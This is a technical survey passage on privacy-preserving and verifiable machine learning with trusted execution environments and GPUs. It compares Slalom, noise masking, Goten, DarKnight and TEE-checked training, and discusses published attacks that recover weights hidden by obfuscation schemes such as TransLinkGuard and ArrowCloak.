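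Running Llama entirely inside TDX took 14 times as long as running it on the unprotected GPU. The same processor without TDX took 13 times as long, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from not using a GPU. With noise masks, the split system took 8.4 times as long as the GPU. For an 800-token answer from Qwen (a token is a word or part of one), the time fell from almost 83 seconds to 36.

Slalom's masks were slower than the noise, adding about 2 seconds to a 400-token Llama answer and almost 5 seconds to an 800-token one. Batan Arachchige and colleagues report an advantage of at most 43% for the noise method, so Slalom is probably somewhat faster than TDX alone. Any gain is far smaller than the 10.7-times speedup on VGG16.

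The comparison may be slightly unfair to Slalom. Both systems kept one of the large matrix products in each layer inside TDX, because noise caused excessive floating-point errors in that product. Slalom's exact arithmetic avoids these errors, so Slalom might have been able to send this product to the GPU too.

None of these times includes preparing the masks. For Llama, the corrections for just two of the matrix products in each layer take up about 1.8 MB per token at four bytes per number, so a 100-token prompt with an 800-token answer would need over 1.6 GB of storage. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that storage can become a problem for both their system and Slalom.

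Rounding also affected the language model more noticeably than the image classifiers, which lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. Batan Arachchige and colleagues generated 200 tokens for each of 100 prompts, always taking the model's top-scoring token, and compared the output with the unmodified model's.

| Masking method | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity of meaning |
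|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% |
| Noise, ε = 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| Noise, ε = 1/√n for n prompt tokens | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% |

An answer with a low token match can still be good, because one early change can alter all the tokens that follow. In the example they print, about the opening of a railway station, Slalom's version still gives the right date. They did not test whether the answers were correct. Their Slalom adaptation used simple 8-bit rounding, and a more careful scheme might match the original output more closely.

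The noise guarantees less privacy for a whole prompt than for a single token, a weakness that Slalom's masks don't share. Batan Arachchige and colleagues use differential privacy, which limits how much the masked data can reveal about any one token. A smaller ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee. At ε = 1, telling two possible tokens apart is at least as hard as deciding which of two bell curves a number came from when their centres are one standard deviation apart. Over a 100-token prompt, ε rises to 10, and curves ten standard deviations apart hardly overlap, so the guarantee becomes very weak.

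Even that figure covers only one operation on the GPU, but the prompt's data goes to the GPU several times in every layer and again as the model generates each token. By the paper's rule for combining guarantees, three masked inputs in each of Llama's 28 layers would raise the value to about 92 before the answer begins. Batan Arachchige and colleagues say a full guarantee should count all of these operations, but they don't do so because the noise required would be overwhelming.

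They rely instead on a test attack, in which they trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the data visible to the GPU in the first layer. Without masks, the reconstructions were about 80% similar in meaning to the originals. With noise at ε = 1, similarity fell to about 5%, and it was still under 7% at ε = 1,000. These results are encouraging, but the attacker never combined data from different layers, which a real host could do. Slalom's masks hide the input even if the host combines data from all layers.

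### GPUs with their own TEEs

Nvidia now sells GPUs with a built-in TEE, which removes the main reason for splitting the work. If the client trusts the GPU as well as the processor, the whole network can run inside protected hardware at or near GPU speed, with no masks, rounding or offline phase. The weights can also stay hidden from the host, because a TEE can conceal a program as well as its input and output (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

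Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that Nvidia has published few specifications for its protected GPUs, and they cite reports that the GPUs' own memory is not encrypted, which would make physical attacks easier. They also expect protected GPUs to be slower than the best unprotected ones, but they give no measurements.

In Slalom's tests, splitting the work between the enclave and the GPU took 8.4 times as long as using an unprotected GPU alone. A GPU of the same type with its own trusted execution environment (TEE) would therefore be faster than the split system if it kept more than about an eighth of its normal speed. Splitting the work would still make sense on a server whose GPU has no TEE, or for a client who trusts the processor's manufacturer but not the GPU's.

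## Can the method cover training, secret weights and transformers?

Slalom can prepare its masks in advance because the enclave has one of the two factors in every multiplication, the weights, before the client's input arrives. It computes the correction rW from weights that stay fixed, and it gives those weights to the GPU. In training, the weights change after every batch of inputs, and secret weights can't be given to the GPU at all. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, some steps multiply two matrices that both depend on the client's input, so the enclave has neither in advance and can't reveal either to the GPU.

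### Training

Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem and gave three difficulties. Slalom multiplies every number by 256 and rounds the result, which works for a trained network whose values stay in a known range. During training, however, weights and gradients (the numbers used to adjust each weight) can change greatly in size. The other two difficulties are that the stored check vector Ws and every stored correction rW go out of date as soon as W changes.

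The check is fairly easy to adapt to training. Training handles inputs in batches, so the enclave can compute a new Ws for each batch and use it for every input in that batch. For a fully connected layer and a batch of 512 inputs, computing Ws takes 1/512 as many multiplications as the layer itself. The masks are harder to adapt because every input needs its own correction, so the enclave can't spread that work across the batch.

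In 2021 Ng, Chow and colleagues, in *Goten*, proposed a way to multiply two matrices a and b while hiding both from the GPUs. It adapts a cryptographic method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. A helper picks random matrices u and v and computes their product z = uv. The enclave calculates e = a − u and f = b − v, which look random to anyone who doesn't know u and v. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

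ab = af + eb − ef + z.

The terms af and eb still contain the secret matrices, so the enclave splits a into two random-looking parts, a₀ and a₁, that add up to a, and does the same with b. One GPU receives a₀, b₀, e and f and returns a₀f + eb₀. Another receives a₁, b₁, e and f and returns a₁f + eb₁ − ef. The enclave adds the two results and z together.

Suppose a = 3 and b = 5, working with single numbers modulo 97. The helper chooses u = 10 and v = 20, so z = uv = 200, which is 6 modulo 97. Then e = a − u = 90 and f = b − v = 82. If the enclave splits 3 into 40 and 60, and 5 into 30 and 72, the GPUs return 63 and 43. Adding these to z gives 112, which is 15 modulo 97, the correct product.

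Goten needs three servers whose owners don't share what they see. Two each have an enclave and a GPU, and the third uses its GPU to produce u, v and z. Any two GPUs that pooled their data could recover a and b. The protocol also doesn't check the GPUs' answers, so it protects privacy but lacks Slalom's integrity guarantee.

Ng and colleagues handled the rounding problem with an existing scheme that finds the largest value in each matrix at every step and sets the scale so that the values fit in 8 bits. This lowered accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, an 11-layer VGG network trained with Goten reached 89% accuracy but not 90%, which the unrounded version reached within 200 passes through the data.

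Ng and colleagues report that Goten trained this network 6.84 times as fast as an enclave alone, at about 197,000 images an hour. They timed the enclave steps on a desktop computer and the network and GPU steps on cloud servers, then combined the timings, because the cloud servers with GPUs had no working SGX. Much of the speedup came from better management of the enclave's memory rather than from the GPU. This made the non-linear layers, which stay in the enclave, run 8 times faster than in the baseline. If the baseline had handled those layers equally well, the overall speedup would have been about 4.3 times.

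The servers also need a fast connection. Ng and colleagues calculated that Goten would run faster than the enclave only above about 100 megabits a second. The speedup would level off at around 8 times near 10 gigabits a second. The two enclaves can replace the third server by preparing u, v and z themselves, but this doubles the running time.

### Mixing inputs across several GPUs

*DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) avoids preparing corrections. Its enclave has the GPUs process the noise along with the input, then combines their answers to cancel the noise. Suppose one GPU receives x + r and another receives x + 2r. They return xW + rW and xW + 2rW. The enclave doubles the first answer and subtracts the second, which leaves xW, so it never has to compute rW itself.

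DarKnight does this for several inputs together. It mixes K inputs and one noise vector in K + 1 ways, using secret random coefficients, and sends each mixture to a different GPU. The enclave then solves a small system of equations to separate the answers. With four inputs, the GPUs do only a quarter more work than they would without noise. The GPUs have access to the weights, as in Slalom, so the weights can change between batches.

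Training also has to calculate how much each weight should change, which depends on the inputs. The enclave only needs the total change over the batch. The GPUs reuse the mixtures they already hold, and the enclave combines their results using secret multipliers that make the noise cancel out.

Privacy depends on the GPUs not colluding. One noise vector protects against a single curious GPU, while protecting against M colluding GPUs takes M noise vectors and K + M GPUs. With one more GPU, the enclave can check the answers by computing them in two ways. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that a client could rent GPUs in different regions or from different companies. That would make collusion less likely, but every layer's data would have to travel between sites, whereas their timings assume a 40-gigabit link.

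DarKnight's average speedup over an enclave alone was 6.5 times for training and 12.5 times for inference. The training speedup works out at about 11 times for VGG16, 5 for ResNet50 and 3 for MobileNetV2, the same pattern as in Slalom. These runs used three GPUs for two inputs, which left no GPU for the integrity check. Three unprotected GPUs were 24 to 41 times faster than DarKnight.

For inference on VGG16, DarKnight was 30% faster than Slalom without integrity checks and 45% faster with them. The comparison favors Slalom by leaving out its offline phase, which DarKnight doesn't need, but it also favors DarKnight, which needs five GPUs to mix four inputs.

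The claim of "perfect privacy" for training seems too strong. It covers the mixed inputs, but DarKnight sends the GPUs each example's error signal (how the loss changes with a layer's output) without a mask. In an ordinary classifier, the error signal at the last layer is negative only for the correct label, so a GPU could read the label of every training example. Hashemi and colleagues argue that the error signals contain no sensitive input data. They acknowledge that the weight updates can leak information, and they reduce this by combining updates over large batches before releasing them.

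### Checking training without hiding the data

A company may be allowed to see the training data but still need to prove that it trained the model properly. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider a company that promises differential privacy, which here limits how much the finished model reveals about any one person's record. The training program does this by capping each record's influence and adding noise. Because noise makes the model less accurate, the company has a reason to cheat.

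Their system uses GPUs without TEEs. The GPU holds the data unencrypted and does the heavy computation, while a TEE on the main processor holds the official copy of the model and generates the noise. After the GPU commits to its result for each training step, the TEE secretly decides whether to recompute that step. If it checks a tenth of the steps, it has a 99.5% chance of catching someone who cheats on 50 steps.

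At that rate, the checks added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time on language-model tasks, whereas training entirely inside the TEE took 8 to 9 times as long. These tests adjusted a small set of added weights in GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, so the GPU had relatively little to send back at each step. The checks slowed training more for an image classifier. Checking one step in fifty added 13% to its training time, and at that rate the chance of catching at least one of 50 bad steps is only about 64%.

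Slalom's check would catch a single wrong multiplication almost every time, but under Ge and colleagues' method, a company that cheats on one step escapes detection nine times in ten. They accept this because occasional cheating gained little in their tests. Manipulating 50 steps improved accuracy or text-quality scores by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was 2.3 points. This argument works for a company that wants a better model, but it is much weaker against someone who wants to expose a particular person, because under the method's worst-case formula, a few bad steps could weaken the privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

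### Secret weights

A developer who installs a private model on a customer's device has the opposite problem from Slalom's client. The customer owns the inputs and the machine, and the developer wants to keep the weights secret from the customer.

Adding a random matrix R to the weights W, as Slalom adds a random vector to the input, hides the weights well but saves the enclave no work. The GPU computes X(W + R) for an input X, and the enclave subtracts XR. But the enclave can't prepare XR before it has X, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) rule out this mask for that reason in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*.

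Designers have turned to cheaper transformations that the enclave can quickly undo.

| Scheme | What it does before the GPU sees the weights | How the enclave gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number | Divides the answer by that number |
| ShadowNet | Applies a cheap, reversible transformation to the weights | Reverses the transformation, after removing a mask from the input |
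| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles the weights | Shuffles the data to match, using a mask to hide the order |
| ArrowCloak | Rescales each column, adds a multiple of one shared vector and shuffles the columns | Subtracts the shared vector's effect and reverses the other changes |

Results published in 2026 suggest that these transformations hide much less than their designers hoped.

TransLinkGuard builds its masks from a small stored set, a shortcut that Slalom doesn't take, and Saini and colleagues exploited this in their attack. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run large language models, and their timings support this. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 187 seconds to produce the first word of an answer with fresh masks, compared with 3.6 seconds with stored ones. A larger stored set would help little, since a 128 MB enclave has room for at most about 56 masks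 per layer. The model copied using the stolen weights was as accurate as the original and ran 13 times faster, because it no longer needed the enclave.

ArrowCloak has a similar weakness in its weights. Rescaling and shuffling leave the direction of each column unchanged. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it slightly, so someone with the public model can match its columns to the disguised ones by direction. ArrowCloak therefore adds the shared vector, which changes the directions and makes individual columns hard to match.

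Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* that this disguise fails when an attacker examines all the columns together. Every column contains some multiple of the same vector, which leaves a pattern across the matrix that the attacker can estimate and remove. Using only the public model and the disguised weights, they matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly across six combinations of model and task. The classifiers they rebuilt this way gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

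ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like an instance of the problem, which does not show that ArrowCloak is hard to break.

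Using more shared vectors does help, but it gives the enclave more work. With 512 of them in BERT-base, a small language model, the rebuilt classifier agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, about what guessing would achieve on a task with two possible answers. But BERT-base has many 768 by 768 matrices. For each one, removing the effects of 512 vectors takes about 786,000 multiplications per input, more than the 590,000 the enclave would need to compute the original product itself.

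Zhou and colleagues looked for the limits of the whole approach. They found that seven published schemes, including SOTER, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, use only four operations on the weights: changing a few entries, adding a small number of shared patterns, shuffling columns and rescaling them. Any combination of the four can be written as

(W + S + L)DΠ,

where S has few non-zero entries, L contains the shared patterns, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. None of these operations hides the columns' directions well. S leaves most entries alone, L affects only a few of the many dimensions, and D and Π never mix one column with another. Zhou and colleagues could build close copies of models protected in this way, even when the enclave regularly changed its secrets, with the help of the public model and less than 1% of the original amount of training data.

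Zhou and colleagues propose two additional operations that mix columns and disturb rows as well. In tests on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, these reduced the average accuracy of the copies to what an attacker could get just by querying the model. They tested the operations only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new defence, and ArrowCloak had also looked safe against the attack it was designed to stop. They do not claim that the operations are secure in general.

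Both this attack and the one on ArrowCloak use a public model as a reference, so they threaten adjusted versions of public models more than models trained from scratch. The attack on small sets of masks doesn't need a reference model.

### Attention in transformers

A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers. Most of its layers multiply these lists by fixed weights, which Slalom can handle. The exception is attention, which lets tokens use information from one another. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the matrix of queries, Q, by the matrix of keys, K, to score how relevant each token is to every other. A non-linear function, softmax, turns the scores into proportions, which the model uses to take weighted averages of the values.

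Both Q and K come from the client's text, so the enclave has to hide both. If it sends Q + u and K + v to one GPU, the answer contains the wanted product QKᵀ along with three others:

(Q + u)(K + v)ᵀ = QKᵀ + Qvᵀ + uKᵀ + uvᵀ.

The enclave can prepare uvᵀ in advance, but Qvᵀ and uKᵀ depend on the text. Computing either takes as much work as computing QKᵀ, so the enclave would do twice the work it was trying to avoid. Masks with a simpler structure would reduce the work of computing these products, but they would leak in the same way as masks built from a small stored set. Goten's method solves the problem by giving the terms with Q and K to two GPUs that each see only part of the data. It needs a new u, v and z for every attention product, and the GPUs' owners must not collude.

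Leaving attention in the enclave is reasonable for short texts. In a standard transformer that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, attention accounts for less than half a percent of the multiplications at 100 tokens. The share grows with the length of the text, and at about 25,000 tokens attention needs as many multiplications as all the fixed weights. Handling attention in the enclave for a long document would lose most of the benefit of the GPU.

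The schemes for secret weights avoid this difficulty because they don't hide the text. In TransLinkGuard, the shuffles cancel out before the attention step, so the GPU works with the ordinary queries, keys and values. That is fine on a customer's own device, but it gives no privacy to clients who send text to someone else's server.

Softmax is even harder to hand over to the GPU because it isn't linear. The exponential of x + r equals the exponential of x times the exponential of r, so the enclave could add a mask r to x and divide out its effect afterwards. But this works with real numbers and not with integers modulo a prime, so the mask can't hide x completely. Shuffling the scores before sending them would also take little compute, but the GPU would still see every score.

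Checking attention is much easier than hiding it. To check the GPU's answer C for the product QKᵀ, the enclave can use Freivalds' original check, which picks a random vector s and tests whether Cs = Q(Kᵀs). This needs no stored vector or long-term secret. For 1,000 tokens and queries of 128 numbers, the check takes about 1.3 million multiplications, while computing the product takes 128 million.

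### Checks that allow for rounding

A floating-point version of Freivalds' check would be useful because simple rounding to integers noticeably changed a language model's output. The check would have to accept the small rounding differences that occur even when the GPU computes correctly.

One way to build such a check is to draw the entries of s from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the GPU's answer is wrong, the two sides of the test differ in each row by a random amount, whose typical size is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in that row. The enclave accepts the answer if the difference is below a set tolerance.

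A row whose error is ten times the tolerance passes one such test about 8% of the time, and five independent tests reduce this to about 3 in a million. A row whose error equals the tolerance passes a single test 68% of the time, and much smaller errors nearly always pass, however often the enclave repeats the test. The exact check catches an error of 1 as reliably as an error of a million. Missing small errors could matter in a language model, where a small change can decide which of two closely matched words comes next.

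Ge and colleagues faced the same problem when their TEE recomputed training steps. An honest GPU's results usually differed only slightly from the TEE's, but on rare steps the difference was at least ten times larger. A strict tolerance would therefore have stopped honest runs, while one loose enough to accept those steps would have let a dishonest GPU alter the model slightly at every step.

They dealt with this by keeping a running total of the differences found in checked steps. The TEE stops the run if the total gets too high. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation in more precise arithmetic and limits how often it will accept such cases. For GPT-2, this keeps the hidden manipulation over a whole run to the equivalent of about nine and a half fully falsified steps, with a 5% chance that more gets through. The limits apply to one combination of GPU and TEE,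 and to runs of a certain length because honest rounding differences also add up over time.
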